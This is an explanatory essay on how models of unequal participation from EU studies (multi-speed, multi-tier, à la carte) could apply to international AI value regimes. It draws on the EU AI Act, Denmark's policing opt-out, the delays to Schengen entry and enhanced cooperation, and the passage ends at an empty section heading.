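# Multi-speed, multi-tier and à la carte participation in shared AI value regimes

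## Shared AI value regimes and unequal participation

States that want common rules on what AI systems may do rarely accept the same rules at the same time. One government signs everything, another wants more time, a third wants an exception for its police, and others stay out. Political scientists who study the European Union have described such arrangements since the 1970s, and their three main models of unequal participation are multi-speed, multi-tier and à la carte. These models are useful for AI policy because governments must now choose, as European governments did over currency and borders, between holding out for rules that everyone can accept and going ahead with rules that only some will accept.

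### What an AI value regime contains

An AI value regime is a set of commitments, binding or not, by which several states agree what AI systems must respect, must do or must not do. A commitment is one rule, or one block of rules, that a state can accept or decline as a unit. Rules that a single state makes for itself are not a regime in this sense, even when they concern values. One example is China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which restrict chatbots from producing content related to the "subversion of state power", according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The EU's AI Act does qualify, because 27 states share it, and it contains examples of four common kinds of commitment.

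The simplest kind is a prohibited use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Bans can also apply to the state. One stops police from using real-time biometric identification (such as live facial recognition) in public places, except for a narrow set of crimes.

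Other commitments give a right to the person affected. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan based on an AI system's score. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, and under the European Commission's *Article 86* the applicant can require the bank to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank has this duty because it used the system, while the company that built the system owes the applicant nothing under this article.

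Duties on developers apply before anyone has suffered harm. A company that puts a high-risk system on the EU market must run a quality management system and show that the product meets the Act's requirements. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to help with this, and a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, which will now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. A state with a small civil service and no standards body of its own will struggle more than the EU to prepare for such a commitment, even if it sincerely shares the value behind the rule.

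The last kind is a duty to report or share information. When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death, its provider must report it to the authorities in the country where it happened. Much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere, because a regulator who learns of a fault in one country can act before the same product fails in another.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) drew on 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies agree on what AI governance should achieve but differ over the means. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who review a system before anyone uses it. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them, while the African Union asks for explanations that make sense within local ways of understanding. The G20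 sets only common principles and lets each member implement them in its own way.

Turbov regards these approaches as functionally equivalent, which is generous. A citizen who receives a notice can contest the decision, but one whose government reviewed the system in private may never learn that a system was involved. Policy documents also record what organisations were willing to publish, and publishing a priority commits their members to little. The convergence is evidence of shared concerns, but much weaker evidence that the same states would accept the same commitments.

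### Who takes part in late 2026

Participation is already unequal. The EU published its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The Act applies in part across the EU's 27 member states and will take full effect in August 2028. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI convention that had 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, which the G20 later endorsed. In 2023 the G7 issued the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, neither of which imposes rules on states. In Shanghai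 on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that founds the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026; Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

AI agreements that cover more states seem to have less legal force. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023, had still not adopted the text in early 2024. The EU's AI Act is backed by fines and covers 27 states. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the EU already had a legislature to pass the Act, so the pattern can't be assumed to hold generally. But *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports a consistent result.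 Its survey, which runs to mid-2025, finds a great many frameworks, mostly soft law, and only a few states that take part actively and continuously in the most significant ones.

Membership also divides politically. China has not signed the Council of Europe convention, nor have Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan or Laos, all founders of the Shanghai organisation. The Carnegie Endowment paper predicted something like this in 2024 and called the result a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping arrangements with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the rest. A regime complex lets a small group go ahead when a larger one cannot agree. It also lets a dissatisfied government seek a friendlier forum, or create one that undermines the existing one.

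States inside a regime have reason to care about who stays outside, even if outsiders break none of its rules, because developers may move risky work to them. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, an essay from March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. If one country requires strict stress tests of advanced models and its neighbour does not, a developer may move the work next door, and the risk moves with it. Marwala names no developer that has done this, so the essay describes an incentive but does not measure how much work has moved.

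### Insiders, outsiders and opt-outs

Participation can also be unequal within a single regime. States that have accepted a given commitment are insiders to it, and the others are outsiders. The same state can therefore be an insider to one rule and an outsider to another, even when both rules are in the same law.

Denmark is in that position under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Recital 41*, Denmark is not bound by several of the Act's limits on policing, including the ban on AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime, the ban on using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics, and the restrictions on real-time biometric identification in public. The exemption applies when Danish authorities process personal data for police work and criminal justice. Denmark is still bound by the ban on social scoring, like any other member.

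This is an opt-out, a recognised exemption of one member from a commitment that binds the others. Brazil is also outside these rules, but it has no opt-out because it never belonged to the EU and so needs no exemption.

Denmark's exemption comes from a protocol to the EU treaties on its place in European justice and police policy, not from an objection to these particular rules. The protocol is much older than the AI Act, so an arrangement that diplomats made for other reasons decided which AI bans apply to Danish police. Ireland has a similar exemption, but under the European Commission's *Recital 40*, it holds only in areas where Ireland has also stayed outside the EU rules on police or judicial cooperation that the data-protection requirements accompany.

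Parts of the AI Act take effect on different dates, but those dates are the same for all 27 EU members, so they do not divide the members into insiders and outsiders.

### Why the vocabulary is European

Scholars call such arrangements differentiated integration. The political scientists Katharina Holzinger and Frank Schimmelfennig use the term for common rules whose area of validity differs from the membership of the organisation that made them. A rule may apply in only some member states, as in the Danish case, or it may also apply in states outside the organisation. Norway is not in the EU but applies about 75 per cent of EU law, according to Leruth and Lord (2015), in *Differentiated integration in the European Union*.

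In most international law, governments join the treaties they want, so partial participation hardly needs a name. Nobody says that a landlocked country has "opted out" of a fisheries agreement it never signed. By contrast, members of the early European Communities, from which the EU grew, were expected to share a single body of policies and obligations, which EU lawyers call the *acquis communautaire*. It was more or less the same for every member at the same time, so exceptions stood out, and politicians and scholars had to find words for them.

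The uniformity was never complete. Leruth and Lord note that the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty of 1957, already contained legal elements of differentiation. But when governments first wrote the general idea of differentiation into the treaties, in the Single European Act of 1986, they required any exemption to be temporary and to disturb the internal market as little as possible.

After that, the exceptions multiplied. Governments added exemptions for individual members to later treaties because those members might otherwise have failed to ratify them. The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 added a procedure that let some members go ahead without the rest. According to Leruth and Lord, member states applied most European rules uniformly until the late 1980s, but by 2015 they were implementing more than half of EU policies in different ways.

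Many observers long assumed that the gaps would close as slower members caught up, but the euro crisis made that harder to believe. The countries that used the euro built new institutions together, including shared bail-out funds and a banking union, and the countries outside it had less and less reason to expect convergence. Leruth and Lord conclude that differentiation had become a permanent organising principle for managing lasting disagreements. Their evidence comes from the EU, which has a treaty, a court and a clear list of members, so anyone can check whether a rule applies to every member. AI regimes have no such common organisation, so the vocabulary of differentiation fits best within a single regime and needs more care when applied to all of them together.

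### Three models and one question

In a multi-speed regime, all members eventually accept the same commitments, but some start later. In a multi-tier regime, a core of states accepts more commitments than the outer circles do, and the difference lasts, whether or not anyone planned it. In an à la carte regime, each state chooses its own commitments, and no fixed core exists.

Whether multi-speed, multi-tier or à la carte participation suits a set of common AI values depends partly on its drawbacks. Participants might become less cohesive as a group once their obligations differ. Bargaining power might also shift, since a state that can decline a rule negotiates from a different position than one that must accept the whole package or leave. It may also become less clear what membership means when two members of the same regime owe each other different things.

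Deciding whether to let members take on different commitments is harder for a regime based on shared values than it was for a common currency. A country that adopts a currency ten years late goes without it until then, but a regime that promises to protect people from abusive surveillance and then exempts some members' police forces may defeat part of its purpose. However, a regime that requires every state to accept every commitment may attract few members, leaving most of the people affected by AI systems outside it.

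## How the three models are told apart

A list of which states have accepted which rules rarely shows which model a regime follows. Two states may look identical on the list because both decline a ban on social scoring, though one declines because its parliament needs five years to rewrite the welfare laws and the other because its government intends to keep using social scoring. Scholars of the EU have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their disagreement is about which differences between such states should have separate names.

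### From metaphors to dimensions

The early work collected metaphors. Helen Wallace, a British political scientist, surveyed them with Adam Ridley in 1985, and *Flying together in a larger and more diverse European Union* (Wallace and Wallace, 1995) updated the list. The updated list has 13 entries, including "concentric circles", "magnetic fields" and "hub and spoke Europe", with notes on where the main phrases came from and whom they upset. "Multi-speed" came out of German debates in the early 1970s and made poorer countries fear that richer ones would leave them behind. "Multi-tier" implied a ranking with little movement between the ranks, so it appealed mostly to governments that expected to be at the top. Opponents of Ralf Dahrendorf's "à la carte" reduced it to "pick and choose".

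In 1996 Alexander Stubb, a political scientist who later became president of Finland, listed about 30 models of differentiated integration. The list helps with reading old speeches, but one arrangement can fit several entries. Stubb called the result "semantic indigestion", a phrase that *A beginner's guide to differentiated integration in the EU* (2013) quotes. To remedy this, he sorted the models by what varies. Under "time", states do the same things at different dates. Under "space", the differences are between groups of countries, and under "matter" they are between policies.

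This scheme became standard, but Holzinger and Schimmelfennig identified a flaw in their 2012 review of the field. Every exemption concerns both a territory and a policy. When Denmark stays out of the euro, the territory is Denmark and the policy is money, so "space" and "matter" describe the case equally well. Only the distinction between temporary and permanent differences still holds. In their view, the models Stubb filed under space differ from those he filed under matter in whether group membership is fixed or flexible.

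Holzinger and Schimmelfennig replaced the three headings with six questions:

- Is the difference temporary or permanent?
- Does it follow territory, or only a function such as schooling?
- Does it divide whole states, or also regions within them?
- Does it rest on the EU treaties or on agreements outside them?
- Do the EU's common institutions decide, or only the states that take part?
- Can non-members join?

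The comparison covers ten models, and each differs from all the others on at least one answer. Multi-speed Europe is temporary, stays inside the treaties and involves only EU members. In à la carte Europe, states form separate regimes outside the treaties, only the participants in a regime decide its rules, and full membership of the EU as a whole no longer exists. One of the ten, proposed by the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger, has no real example in the EU. It consists of overlapping jurisdictions, each with a single task and its own power to tax, which members could enter and leave freely.

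Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations, and Holzinger and Schimmelfennig accept that their ten models cover only some of them. For AI, asking whether a rule lies inside or outside "the treaties" means little where no common treaty exists. Who decides matters a great deal, because a state that has declined a commitment but still votes on its wording is in a much better position than one without a vote.

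### Where variable geometry belongs

"Variable geometry" has been the hardest term to place. Wallace and Wallace trace it to French planning documents and speeches of the late 1970s, including some by Jacques Delors, later president of the European Commission. The image comes from aircraft whose wings change position for different kinds of flight. The term's first users had industrial projects in mind, in which countries with a space or aerospace industry would form one consortium and countries with other strengths would form another. The term was inoffensive because it did not rank countries and left each government to choose, and politicians soon applied it to almost any kind of uneven participation.

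Scholars disagree on where Stubb's scheme puts variable geometry. Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger (2011), in *Ever looser union?*, report that Stubb paired variable geometry with space and à la carte with matter, while Holzinger and Schimmelfennig put both under matter. Variable geometry comes close to multi-tier, a lasting division between groups of countries, if it is classed under space, but close to à la carte, with different groups for different subjects, if it is classed under matter.

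An example from Wallace and Wallace shows why both readings of the term are tempting. In 1995 they expected that Britain might join a core group on defence but not on currency, while Austria and Denmark might do the reverse. Each subject has a core, as in a multi-tier regime, but no single group of states forms the core on every subject. The term is best kept for cases where different groups of states cooperate on different subjects, and it is too loose to serve as a separate model.

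### Three models and a table

In *Ever Looser Union?*, Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2020) reduce the vocabulary to three models: multi-speed, multi-tier and "multi-menu", their name for à la carte. In *Attitudes of national decision-makers towards differentiated integration in the European Union*, Telle, Badulescu and Fernandes (2022) say the models are based on three properties: which states a policy covers, how far it centralises decisions, and how long the differences last.

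Telle and colleagues add that multi-tier differs from multi-menu mainly in whether a core exists, both as an organisation and as a group of members. In their own study they merged the two into "multi-end Europe", partly because they doubted that national politicians would tell them apart. That was reasonable in a study of attitudes, but it would hide too much in the design of an AI regime, because a government outside a core faces an organised group that can set terms, and a menu has no such group.

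To make the definitions exact, suppose that four invented states, Arvia, Belmar, Corland and Dunmore, have negotiated three commitments: a ban on social scoring, a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and a duty to report serious AI incidents. The table shows which commitments each state accepts now and three possible situations in ten years.

| State | Now | In ten years: multi-speed | In ten years: multi-tier | In ten years: à la carte |
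|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | ban, explanation, reporting | ban, explanation, reporting | ban, explanation, reporting | ban, explanation, reporting |
| Belmar | ban, explanation | ban, explanation, reporting | ban, explanation, reporting | ban, explanation |
| Corland | ban | ban, explanation, reporting | ban, explanation | ban, reporting |
| Dunmore | none | ban, explanation, reporting | ban | reporting |

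The "now" column is the same for all three models, so it is not enough to identify which one the four states are following. An observer would also need to know what the states have agreed about the future and how they make decisions. Three questions, asked in order, help apply the definitions to each case, though no scholar has published them as a test.

**Does every row fill by an agreed date?** The regime is multi-speed if all four states have bound themselves to accept all three commitments by a set date, such as 2036. A promise to "work towards" a right to explanation doesn't count, and neither does a row that fills only because a new government changed its mind. If the date passes and gaps remain, the answer changes to no, whatever the agreement says.

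The reason for a gap helps indicate whether it will close. Wallace and Wallace distinguish objective differences, such as climate or level of development, from differences of taste, such as Irish and British attitudes to abortion at the time. A state that lacks trained inspectors can train them, but one that dislikes a rule may still dislike it in ten years. They also warn that governments present preferences as objective obstacles, so a request for more time is weak evidence by itself that the obstacle is objective.

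**If some states will not end up accepting every commitment, are the states' commitments nested around an organised core?** Commitments are nested when the states can be ordered so that each state's set contains the next one's. In the multi-tier column, Arvia and Belmar accept all three commitments, Corland accepts two, and Dunmore accepts one of those two. If Arvia and Belmar also run a joint secretariat and alone decide on new rules, they form an organised core and the regime is multi-tier.

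**If neither description fits, the regime is à la carte.** In the last column, Belmar has the right to explanation without the reporting duty, and Corland has the reporting duty without the right to explanation. Neither state's commitments include all of the other's, so the sets cannot be nested. Belmar and Dunmore have no commitments in common. Arvia accepts every commitment, but a core requires more than one state.

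### Two hard cases

Rows can be nested by accident. Suppose the four states never form a core and each tosses a coin over each commitment. Three commitments allow eight different sets, so four states can choose in 8⁴ = 4,096 ways. The rows are nested in 1,066 of these, or about 26 per cent (counting equal sets as nested). With six commitments the figure falls to about 1.4 per cent.

Accidental nesting is probably more common than it would be if governments chose their commitments at random. If a ban on social scoring requires almost no change and a reporting duty requires a new agency, most states that accept the duty will also accept the ban. The table then appears to show tiers, although it only reflects how hard each commitment is to meet. This is why the question about nesting includes the words "organised core". The signs of such a core are separate meetings, a shared budget or secretariat,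 and above all control over decisions. In proposals for a "core Europe", such as that of the German politicians Wolfgang Schäuble and Karl Lamers in 1994, only core members would decide on matters of the political union. If Arvia has no more say over the reporting duty than Dunmore does, the regime is à la carte, even if the commitments are nested.

The EU also shows the reverse, a stable core without neat nesting. The Jacques Delors Institute's *A Differentiated View of Differentiated Integration* (2015) describes a core of six states that take part in most projects, while the outsiders vary from case to case. Strictly, this arrangement isn't nested, since one outsider may have joined a project on borders and another a project on tax. But Telle and colleagues distinguished multi-tier from multi-menu by whether there was a lasting core, and on that criterion the arrangement is multi-tier,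 though imperfectly nested. So when the two criteria conflict, classification should depend on whether there is a lasting core.

The other hard case is a regime with a required minimum and optional commitments beyond it. Suppose all four states must accept the ban on social scoring but may accept either, both or neither of the other two commitments. Arvia adds the right to explanation, Belmar adds the reporting duty, Corland adds both, and Dunmore adds neither. The rows are not nested, so the questions lead to à la carte, even though every state must accept the ban.

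Distinguishing a floor from a core solves this problem. A floor is a set of commitments that every member accepts, while a core is a group of states that accept more than the others. The invented regime has a floor but no core, so "à la carte above a floor" describes it accurately. The size of the floor then matters more than the label, because a regime with 90 compulsory commitments and ten optional ones would have little in common with a regime where the numbers were reversed. The original image of variable geometry fits this case rather well because, as Wallace and Wallace point out, the wings of the aircraft moved while its body stayed the same.

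### EU exemptions since 1958

Schimmelfennig and Winzen also checked which model the EU resembles. Their mapping uses a record of exemptions in EU treaties, and a companion dataset covers ordinary EU laws. In *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023) update the treaty figures and explain the counting rule. One exemption means that one member state is legally outside one EU policy, or at least one relevant treaty article, for an unbroken period. Denmark's exemption from monetary union affects many articles but counts once, from 1993 onwards, and Britain's counted as another. When governments later added a treaty on a bail-out fund for the euro, staying out of it counted as another exemption.

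On this evidence, most EU differentiation has been multi-speed. By early 2023, almost 90 per cent of the exemptions created when new members joined had expired. A typical one delayed the right of workers from a new member state to take jobs freely in the old ones. Exemptions lasted longer where the EU moved into what political scientists call core state powers, such as money, borders, policing and defence. More than 40 per cent of all exemptions agreed in those areas were still active. *Ever Looser Union?* warns that integration in these areas may divide the EU permanently.

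A few countries hold the durable exemptions. *Mapping Differentiated Integration*, the book's data chapter, describes a small and stable periphery that Denmark and the United Kingdom created by staying out of several policies. Britain left the EU in 2020, and Schimmelfennig and Tekin place Denmark alone in the periphery. Denmark is less of an outsider than its legal status suggests, since it belongs to the Schengen area of open borders, cooperates with the EU police agency Europol and voted in 2022 to give up its exemption from EU defence policy. A middle group, mostly countries that don't use the euro, sits between Denmark and the core. This pattern rests so heavily on two countries, one of which has left, that it is weak evidence of how outer tiers behave in general.

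The mapping shows no trend towards an "ever looser union", the phrase that gives the book its title and plays on the EU's promise of "ever closer union". After the enlargements of 2004 and 2007, the number of active treaty exemptions fluctuated around a level about six times higher than before. But the EU had also gained members and powers, and each new member or policy creates more chances for an exemption. *Differentiated EU integration* (2020), a working paper by Schimmelfennig and Winzen, reports that the number of exemptions stayed roughly constant relative to this growth. By early 2023 only 61 treaty exemptions were active, the fewest since the eastern enlargement.

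Ordinary legislation gives a similar result. *Opting out from European Union legislation* (Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues, 2017) covers every legislative act from 1958 to 2012, coded from the EU's official journal. Of 4,456 new acts, 752 (17 per cent) exempted at least one member state from some provision. Counted by article, the share was 3.5 per cent (2,052 of 58,439). Among all acts in force, the share with an active exemption moved between 10 and 20 per cent until 1990 and between 5 and 10 per cent afterwards.

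Both datasets record only formal exemptions, so they miss cases where a government accepts a rule and then ignores it. Duttle and colleagues acknowledge that the counts also do not reflect importance, so staying out of the euro counts the same as an exemption on how to declare types of waste. They decided against weighting the cases because the weights could introduce bias. "Mostly multi-speed" therefore means only that most exemptions end, and a few permanent ones may matter more than hundreds that expired on time.

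Scholars read the same record differently partly because some count exemptions, most of which are temporary, while others compare countries. Malang and Schraff (2023) regard a two-tier Europe as the best description because some countries have many exemptions while those in the core have almost none. Chiocchetti (2023), using revised data up to 2020, concludes that the EU has used differentiation in a "reluctant and eclectic manner", which fits neither reading perfectly.

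The mapping chapter also reports no sign of a multi-menu Europe, but this finding is harder to apply to AI. Both datasets count departures from rules that members are expected to share, so they were unlikely to show menu-style participation. Most international AI agreements bind only the states that sign them, so this kind of participation may be much more common in AI.

The models also differ in the subjects they cover. Over 90 per cent of the treaty exemptions that Duttle and colleagues describe concern the internal market, Schengen or monetary union. Schimmelfennig, in *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union*, argues that people generally consider it illegitimate for basic values such as human rights or the rule of law to apply in some member states and not in others, even where this would be technically feasible. A duty to report AI incidents resembles a market rule, so a state that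 cannot yet meet it might well catch up, as most new EU members did. Limits on what police may do with AI concern rights but also restrict a core state power. Denmark has an exemption with no end date from several of the AI Act's limits on policing, which suggests that governments may put state power before rights in such cases.

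## Multi-speed participation with a common end point

By 1975 the nine members of the European Communities had promised one another an economic and monetary union but had made little progress towards it. Leo Tindemans, the Belgian prime minister, consulted people in every member country and proposed a way forward in a report on European union (reproduced by the archive CVCE, 1997). He took up the idea of members moving at different speeds, which was already about a year old, and added conditions to it. Wallace and Wallace trace the phrase to a November 1974 speech by Willy Brandt, the former German chancellor.

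Tindemans reasoned that the nine economies differed too much for all of them to reach every stage together, and that insisting on it would stop progress. States that could go ahead therefore had a duty to do so. Others could wait, but only for reasons that the Council, where the governments vote, accepted as valid. States that went ahead would give the others whatever help they could to catch up, and the others would still take part in assessing the results. Tindemans insisted that this was not "Europe à la carte", because all nine governments would commit to the same final objective and only the timescales would vary.

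His test case was the "snake", an arrangement that kept the exchange rates of some European currencies stable against each other. Countries outside the snake would not manage it, but they would take part in discussions about it, including any on changing the central rates. They would get help with joining case by case, through regional, social, industrial and agricultural policy.

Tindemans himself pointed out that governments had no real political agreement to build a common monetary policy, and that their experts did not agree on how to build one. His proposal depended on an agreed destination, but there was none in the field for which he designed it. He also proposed no date. Governments showed little enthusiasm, according to CVCE, and federalists, who wanted a more united Europe, found the report too timid.

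Twenty years later, Wallace and Wallace chose a flock of flying geese as a friendlier image than fast and slow lanes. Geese fly in a V without a permanent leader. They rotate because the birds at the front and back work hardest, and when a tired bird drops out, others go with it and help it return. In Tindemans's scheme the strongest economies would probably always have led, whereas any member of the flock may lead on one stretch and struggle on the next. Geese also form a V mostly when they know where they are going, and fly in a huddle when they don't. Wallace and Wallace admitted that a sceptic might compare the EU's members to eagles, sparrows and a few chickens rather than geese.

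### What the model requires

Together, the two proposals set four requirements for a multi-speed regime: an agreed end point, a date or objective test for joining, help for states that are behind, and a say over the end point for states that join late.

A state can be called late only if there is an agreed end point, but politicians often use "multi-speed" even when there is none. Wallace and Wallace describe a stricter German version from 1984, *abgestufte Integration* (graduated integration), in which every state accepts the objective and the law limits any delay. Its proponents allowed no delay in the core of the common market. An AI regime could similarly allow no delay on a few bans and offer extra time only for the other rules.

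A fixed date for full participation doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, but it may arrive before a state has trained a single inspector. A readiness test lets a state in when it is ready, but someone has to judge whether the state has passed, and that assessor may have reasons to keep it out. Without a date or a test, the delay lasts as long as the slower state or the existing members find it convenient.

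Help matters because a common standard is harder to meet for members that start further from it. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, countries had to meet the economic criteria for the single currency largely on their own. Wallace and Wallace warned that this could divide richer members from poorer ones, perhaps permanently. They were too pessimistic about their two test cases, Belgium and Italy, which both adopted the euro at its launch in 1999. But both were founding members with considerable political weight, and a small state without money or allies may fare worse.

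The history of the Schengen area shows most clearly why states that join later need a say in the rules. Its five founding governments were determined to fix the rules before anyone else joined, so later members could only adapt to rules written for other countries. Wallace and Wallace suggested making a state's voice depend partly on its commitment. A state with objective reasons for waiting would normally keep its voice in policy discussions and could receive support, while a state that refused to commit itself on political grounds might lose some of that voice and support.

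InDivEU's *When and how to use differentiated integration*, a manual from a European research project, gives similar advice. It recommends explicitly temporary provisions, clear criteria for joining and policies that help states converge, because these may make a scheme more legitimate to both insiders and outsiders. It also reports that people seem to regard schemes as fairer when all countries join in the end. This finding is about perceptions, and a scheme that looks fair at the start can still leave some countries waiting years to join.

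### Delay and disagreement

The main objection to using this model for values is that extra time doesn't resolve a disagreement about the end point. If a state intends to keep using social scoring, giving it until 2036 to adopt a ban only postpones the argument. A later deadline can help if the government has already accepted the ban and is asking for time to carry it out.

Besides objective differences and differences of taste, Wallace and Wallace identify a third kind, contingent political preference, which is the position of the government in office rather than a lasting national view. They would accommodate objective differences and tolerate many differences of taste, provided these do not undermine common rules or harm other members. They find contingent preferences much harder to accommodate, because making room in common law for one party's programme looks like taking sides in another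 country's politics. One of their examples is the Maastricht agreement on social policy, from which Britain's Conservative government had obtained an exemption.

The ranking changes if the question is which gaps will close. Objective gaps are still the easiest, but contingent preferences now come ahead of differences of taste, because they may disappear at the next election, as Britain's social exemption did after Labour won in 1997. (They may also come back at the one after.)

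Real cases are hard to sort into these categories. Wallace and Wallace mention Ireland's abortion rules under taste in one chapter and under contingent preference in another, and a committee of governments, each with an interest in the answer, is unlikely to do better. This is another reason to check whether a state has bound itself to a date before asking why it wants more time. A government can sign insincerely, but if it then misses the date, the other members can point to a broken promise.

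Defenders of the model reply that values converge through shared practice. Officials who apply the same rules for ten years come to see them as normal, even if the rules first looked like a foreign imposition. Some evidence supports this. Before Austria, Finland and Sweden joined the EU in 1995, they took part in the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's market law to non-members. Wallace and Wallace judged that this had been a useful learning process and had made the membership talks easier. But the three countries mostly learned how the rules worked, and the EU had to adapt too. On the environment, where the applicants had stricter standards, the EU gave itself four years to review its own legislation.

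Other cases count against the reply. Britain and Denmark joined in 1973 and were still the best-known doubters in 1995, and Britain left in 2020 after 47 years of shared practice. Danish voters gave up their exemption from EU defence policy in 2022, but they voted about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the invasion explains the change at least as well as three decades of working with the EU. Most exemptions for new members have expired on time, but these states had agreed to the end point when they joined, so their record is weak evidence about states that have not agreed to one. Wallace and Wallace doubted that tastes would always converge and thought some people found this hard to accept.

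A few cases cannot settle the matter, but they give a regime little reason to count on convergence that nobody has promised. The reply is more convincing in a weaker form, which is that shared rules may change what governments do without changing what they believe. The government's conduct is what matters to someone walking past a police camera.

### How a delay can harden

A state that accepts the common end point and meets the entry requirements can still be kept out. Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007, and in 2011 the European Commission found that they met the requirements for full membership of Schengen, according to the news site Travel Tomorrow. Other member states then vetoed their entry. Croatia joined the EU in 2013 but entered Schengen before them, in 2023.

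Bulgaria and Romania joined Schengen in stages. Checks at air and sea borders ended on 31 March 2024. OSW's *Bulgaria and Romania join Schengen area* (2024) reports that the Bulgarian, Romanian and Austrian governments signed a declaration in Budapest that November, after which Austria withdrew its veto. The Council took the final decision on 12 December 2024, and checks at land borders ended on 1 January 2025. *Bulgaria and Romania Fully Join Schengen* (Pingen, 2025) gives the full sequence. The two countries had waited 18 years since joining the EU, and at least 13 since passing the test.

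Telle and colleagues, writing before the vetoes were lifted, used this case as their main example of how an involuntary exclusion becomes "quasi-permanent". New members usually accept temporary limits in exchange for early entry, but once the limits seem permanent, they start to look like a move towards second-class membership. In 1995, Wallace and Wallace made a related distinction between states that exclude themselves, which a union can tolerate, and states that others exclude, which may destabilise it.

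Bulgaria and Romania both eventually joined, but their entry doesn't show that the multi-speed model succeeded, because nothing in the model brought it about. The two countries had an agreed destination and an objective test, but the result of the test bound nobody. The destination had also changed by the time they entered, after more than a decade spent qualifying for open borders. OSW notes that several countries, including Germany and France, had recently brought back checks at their own internal borders because of migration.

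### Enhanced cooperation

The EU has a procedure, called "enhanced cooperation", that makes it harder for a leading group to exclude other members. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, at least nine states may, as a last resort, use the EU's institutions to pursue a project that the EU as a whole cannot achieve within a reasonable period. Participation must stay open to every member state at any time. The minimum of nine also restrains the large countries. Friends of Europe's *Defragmenting the Single Market through 'Enhanced Cooperation'* points out that the "E6", a group with more than 70 per cent of the EU's population and economic output, would still have to persuade at least three smaller states.

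*Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions* of the EU's other main treaty sets out the detailed rules. All members of the Council can take part in the discussions, but only participating states vote. A state that wants to join later must meet the original conditions and accept the laws the group has already passed. It applies to the Commission, which has four months to confirm the state's participation. If the Commission finds the state isn't ready, it must specify what is missing and set a deadline for reviewing the application again. After a second refusal, the state can take its case to the Council.

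If Schengen had worked this way in 2011, a positive assessment by the Commission would have been enough to admit Bulgaria and Romania, and no single government could have delayed them. The safeguard is weaker in foreign and security policy, where the Council decides whether to admit a latecomer. The participating states must agree unanimously, so any one of them can delay its entry.

An EU loan to Ukraine shows the limits of keeping enhanced cooperation open to states that join later. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, but Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia would not back the loan. The other 24 states asked to use enhanced cooperation, and the Council authorised it on 29 January 2026, according to the European Parliament. The three states that stayed out pay nothing towards the loan and can still join. However, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision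 authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan* (2026) requires any state that joins later to share in guaranteeing all the debt, including debt the EU took on before that state joined and had a vote.

Nobody expects the three to catch up, either. They had not promised to join later, and they stayed out by political choice rather than for lack of means. The arrangement allows later entry but has no common end point, so it isn't multi-speed in the strict sense. To be multi-speed, an AI regime that copied the procedure would need to add a promise to join later.

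### Staged dates in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act at first looks like a multi-speed regime because it has applied in steps since it entered into force in August 2024. Parliament approved amendments to some of these steps on 16 June 2026 and the Council did so on 29 June, and they took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The main dates from December 2026 onwards come from the Council's statement, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, and from *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

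| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; transparency duties for systems that generate synthetic content and were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | National authorities must have set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision |
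| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

These steps set different dates for different kinds of rules, and sometimes for older and newer AI systems, but the dates are the same in every member state, so the Act isn't multi-speed. When it became clear that the high-risk rules could not start on time, the EU postponed them for every member state.

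A common timetable makes sense for product rules because goods circulate freely in the single market. If one country had an extra three years, a developer could place an untested system on the market there and sell it everywhere else. The late technical standards, which were part of the reason for the postponement, also affected all members equally. Separate timetables are easier to defend for duties that fall on governments, such as setting up sandboxes, where a year's delay mostly inconveniences the country's own companies.

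### What a true AI case would look like

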